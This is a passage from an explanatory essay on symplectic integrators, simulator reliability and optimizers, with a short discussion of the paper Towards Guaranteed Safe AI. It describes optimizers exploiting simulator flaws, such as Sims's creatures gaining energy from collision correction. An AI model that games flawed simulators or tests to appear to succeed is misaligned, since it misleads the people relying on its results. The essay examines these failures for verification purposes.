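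Repeating a run in a second program can't reveal an error that both programs share. The floating solar panels would have passed with any ray tracer, because the missing rule was about structural support. A repeat run can also confirm that a trajectory is accurate when a better one exists. Lobatto IIIA computed the rocket's path accurately, but the optimizer had missed a better solution. For chaotic systems, researchers have to compare averages over many runs. And if they keep searching until a design also passes the second integrator, they are selecting for errors in both.

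### Where the guarantee lapses

According to the theory, symplectic integrators can become unreliable when the time step is long compared with the period of the fastest vibration, when forces jump, or when the step size or parameters change during a run. These conditions may be rare in ordinary simulations, but an optimizer can steer toward them. Limiting the optimizer to inputs for which the simulator is known to be accurate is therefore sensible, although it may exclude good designs. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the robot controllers had moved far from the training data, and a simple distance check could have flagged this.

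These limits matter most when people use a simulator to show that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee, based on a model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. The guarantee holds only relative to that model, so if the model is a numerical simulation, a proof about it can be correct while the real system fails. The paper also warns that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and it recommends that the model, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

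For the spring, this would mean calculating a range of energies certain to include the true one. At ωh = 0.1 the range could be about a quarter of a per cent wide. At ωh = 1.99 it would span a factor of 100, so nobody could certify a design that depended on the result. Such ranges are much harder to calculate for a complicated machine, and ranges that are too wide rule out safe designs as well as unsafe ones.

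### Contact, friction and motors

These lessons are weaker for robots than for planets and molecules because motors add energy and friction removes it, so a robot's total energy should change. The nearest equivalent of an energy check is a power balance, which compares the change in energy with the work done by the motors minus the losses. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael note that this balance also has numerical drift.

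Contact is a bigger problem because the force on a foot appears almost instantly when it touches the ground, while the theorem for the Verlet method requires smooth forces. Cheney's robots gained their energy from the way the program corrected collisions. Some of Sims's creatures did too, launching themselves into the air by knocking two of their own corners together. A symplectic integrator probably wouldn't have prevented either problem.

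Robot trials are also short. One of Sims's creatures might swim for ten seconds of simulated time, or roughly 300 to 1,500 steps, while the Digital Orrery took more than nine billion. A slow drift has little time to build up in a thousand steps, so a high-order non-symplectic method may be better, as it was for short runs on the spring.

Neither molecular dynamics nor planetary astronomy had to deal with an adversary. Roundoff in Jupiter's orbit was no more likely to favour one theory of the solar system than another. Researchers sometimes chose steps that made their energy plots look good, but they tried a few dozen settings, not millions. The stress test by Sharma and colleagues is closer to what is needed for a simulator that optimizers will search, because it used an optimizer to look for the integrator's failures before anyone relied on the results. Their shortcut of burning as much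 fuel as possible is specific to rockets, so engineers would need a different one for each kind of machine.
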